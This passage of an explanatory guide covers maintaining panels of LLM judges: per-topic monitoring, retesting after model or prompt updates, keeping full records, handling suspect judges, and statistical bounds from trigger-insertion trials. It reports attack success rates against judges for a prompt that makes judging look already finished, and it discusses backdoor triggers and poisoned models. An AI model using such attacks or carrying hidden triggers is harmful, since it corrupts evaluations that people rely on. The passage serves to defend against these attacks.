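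The developer should also monitor each topic separately. In Li's experiments, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild fall in answer quality on one topic, while separate monitors did. A single monitor could also miss a change in a judge's verdicts on one topic.

Anchors don't cover new kinds of content, and an attacker who recognizes them can have the judge score them honestly. Fresh samples help with both problems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. During tests, people rate about 300 new explanations a week. If the judges' agreement with these ratings falls too far, an automated process revises the rubric, subject to human review. Spread evenly over 20 topics, 300 explanations would be only 15 per topic,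 so a developer would need to combine several weeks of ratings to spot a problem on one topic.

### Retesting after an update

Any change to a model or prompt calls for a new test, even if it looks like an improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model as judges. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, and the difference on paired choices never exceeded 2.2 points.

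A judge's prompt can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues tested an attack that makes the judging appear already finished. Replacing a plain prompt template with a more detailed one raised the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B from 37.5% to 96.3%, but lowered it against Llama 3.1 8B from 6.7% to zero. The developer therefore has to test each judge with the exact prompt it will use.

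When a developer updates a judge, the old and new versions should judge the same items. Yang and colleagues compare them with McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one version gets right. Suppose that on 400 items the old version alone is right on 30 and the new version alone on 14. The new version is four points less accurate. If the two versions were equally accurate in general, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The developer should then replay the simulated attacks on the whole panel, because an update can make a judge's errors overlap more with the other judges' errors even if its accuracy stays the same.

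These comparisons require good records. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A but didn't record when this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of an apparent 30-point improvement came from the debate. A developer should record every raw reply, whether the program could read it, and the exact model and prompt versions.

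### Replacing a suspect judge

If a judge looks suspicious, the developer can stop counting its votes but keep running it to collect more evidence. The developer also needs to check any other judge that shares its base model, teacher model or software. If the developer replaces the suspicious judge, the new one has to go through the full replay with the rest of the panel.

The developer also has to deal with the labels the suspect has already influenced. Under a plain majority vote, one judge could have changed the verdict only on items where its vote was pivotal. In the earlier example with seven judges, that is about 820 of the 10,000 items, and people can review those first. If several judges are suspect, the program has to find the items whose verdicts they could have changed together.

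### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the developer inserts known triggers into 300 randomly chosen items and the panel labels all of them correctly. The developer can be 95% confident that the panel's failure rate on such items is below roughly 1%, because a panel that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of labeling all 300 correctly ($0.99^{300}$). With only 50 items, all labeled correctly, the upper limit would be 5.8%.

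The limit applies only to the triggers the developer tried, on similar items and with the same versions of the judges. If the 300 trials used ten trigger words, the limit doesn't cover an eleventh. Finding unknown triggers is a separate research problem. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing methods that search for triggers without the training data or a clean copy of the model. Such methods need the model's weights, which a developer doesn't have for closed judges.
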